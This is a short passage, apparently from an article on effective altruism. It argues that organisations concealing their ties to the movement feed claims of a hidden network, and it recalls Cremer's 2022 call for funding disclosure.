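But when people with real ties to effective altruism drop the name and stop mentioning those ties, opponents can present each one they uncover as proof of a hidden network, and they will sometimes be partly right. Organisations could weaken that charge by publishing who funds them and how their founders are connected to the movement. In 2022, long before the Pentagon took an interest, Cremer asked them to disclose their funding.
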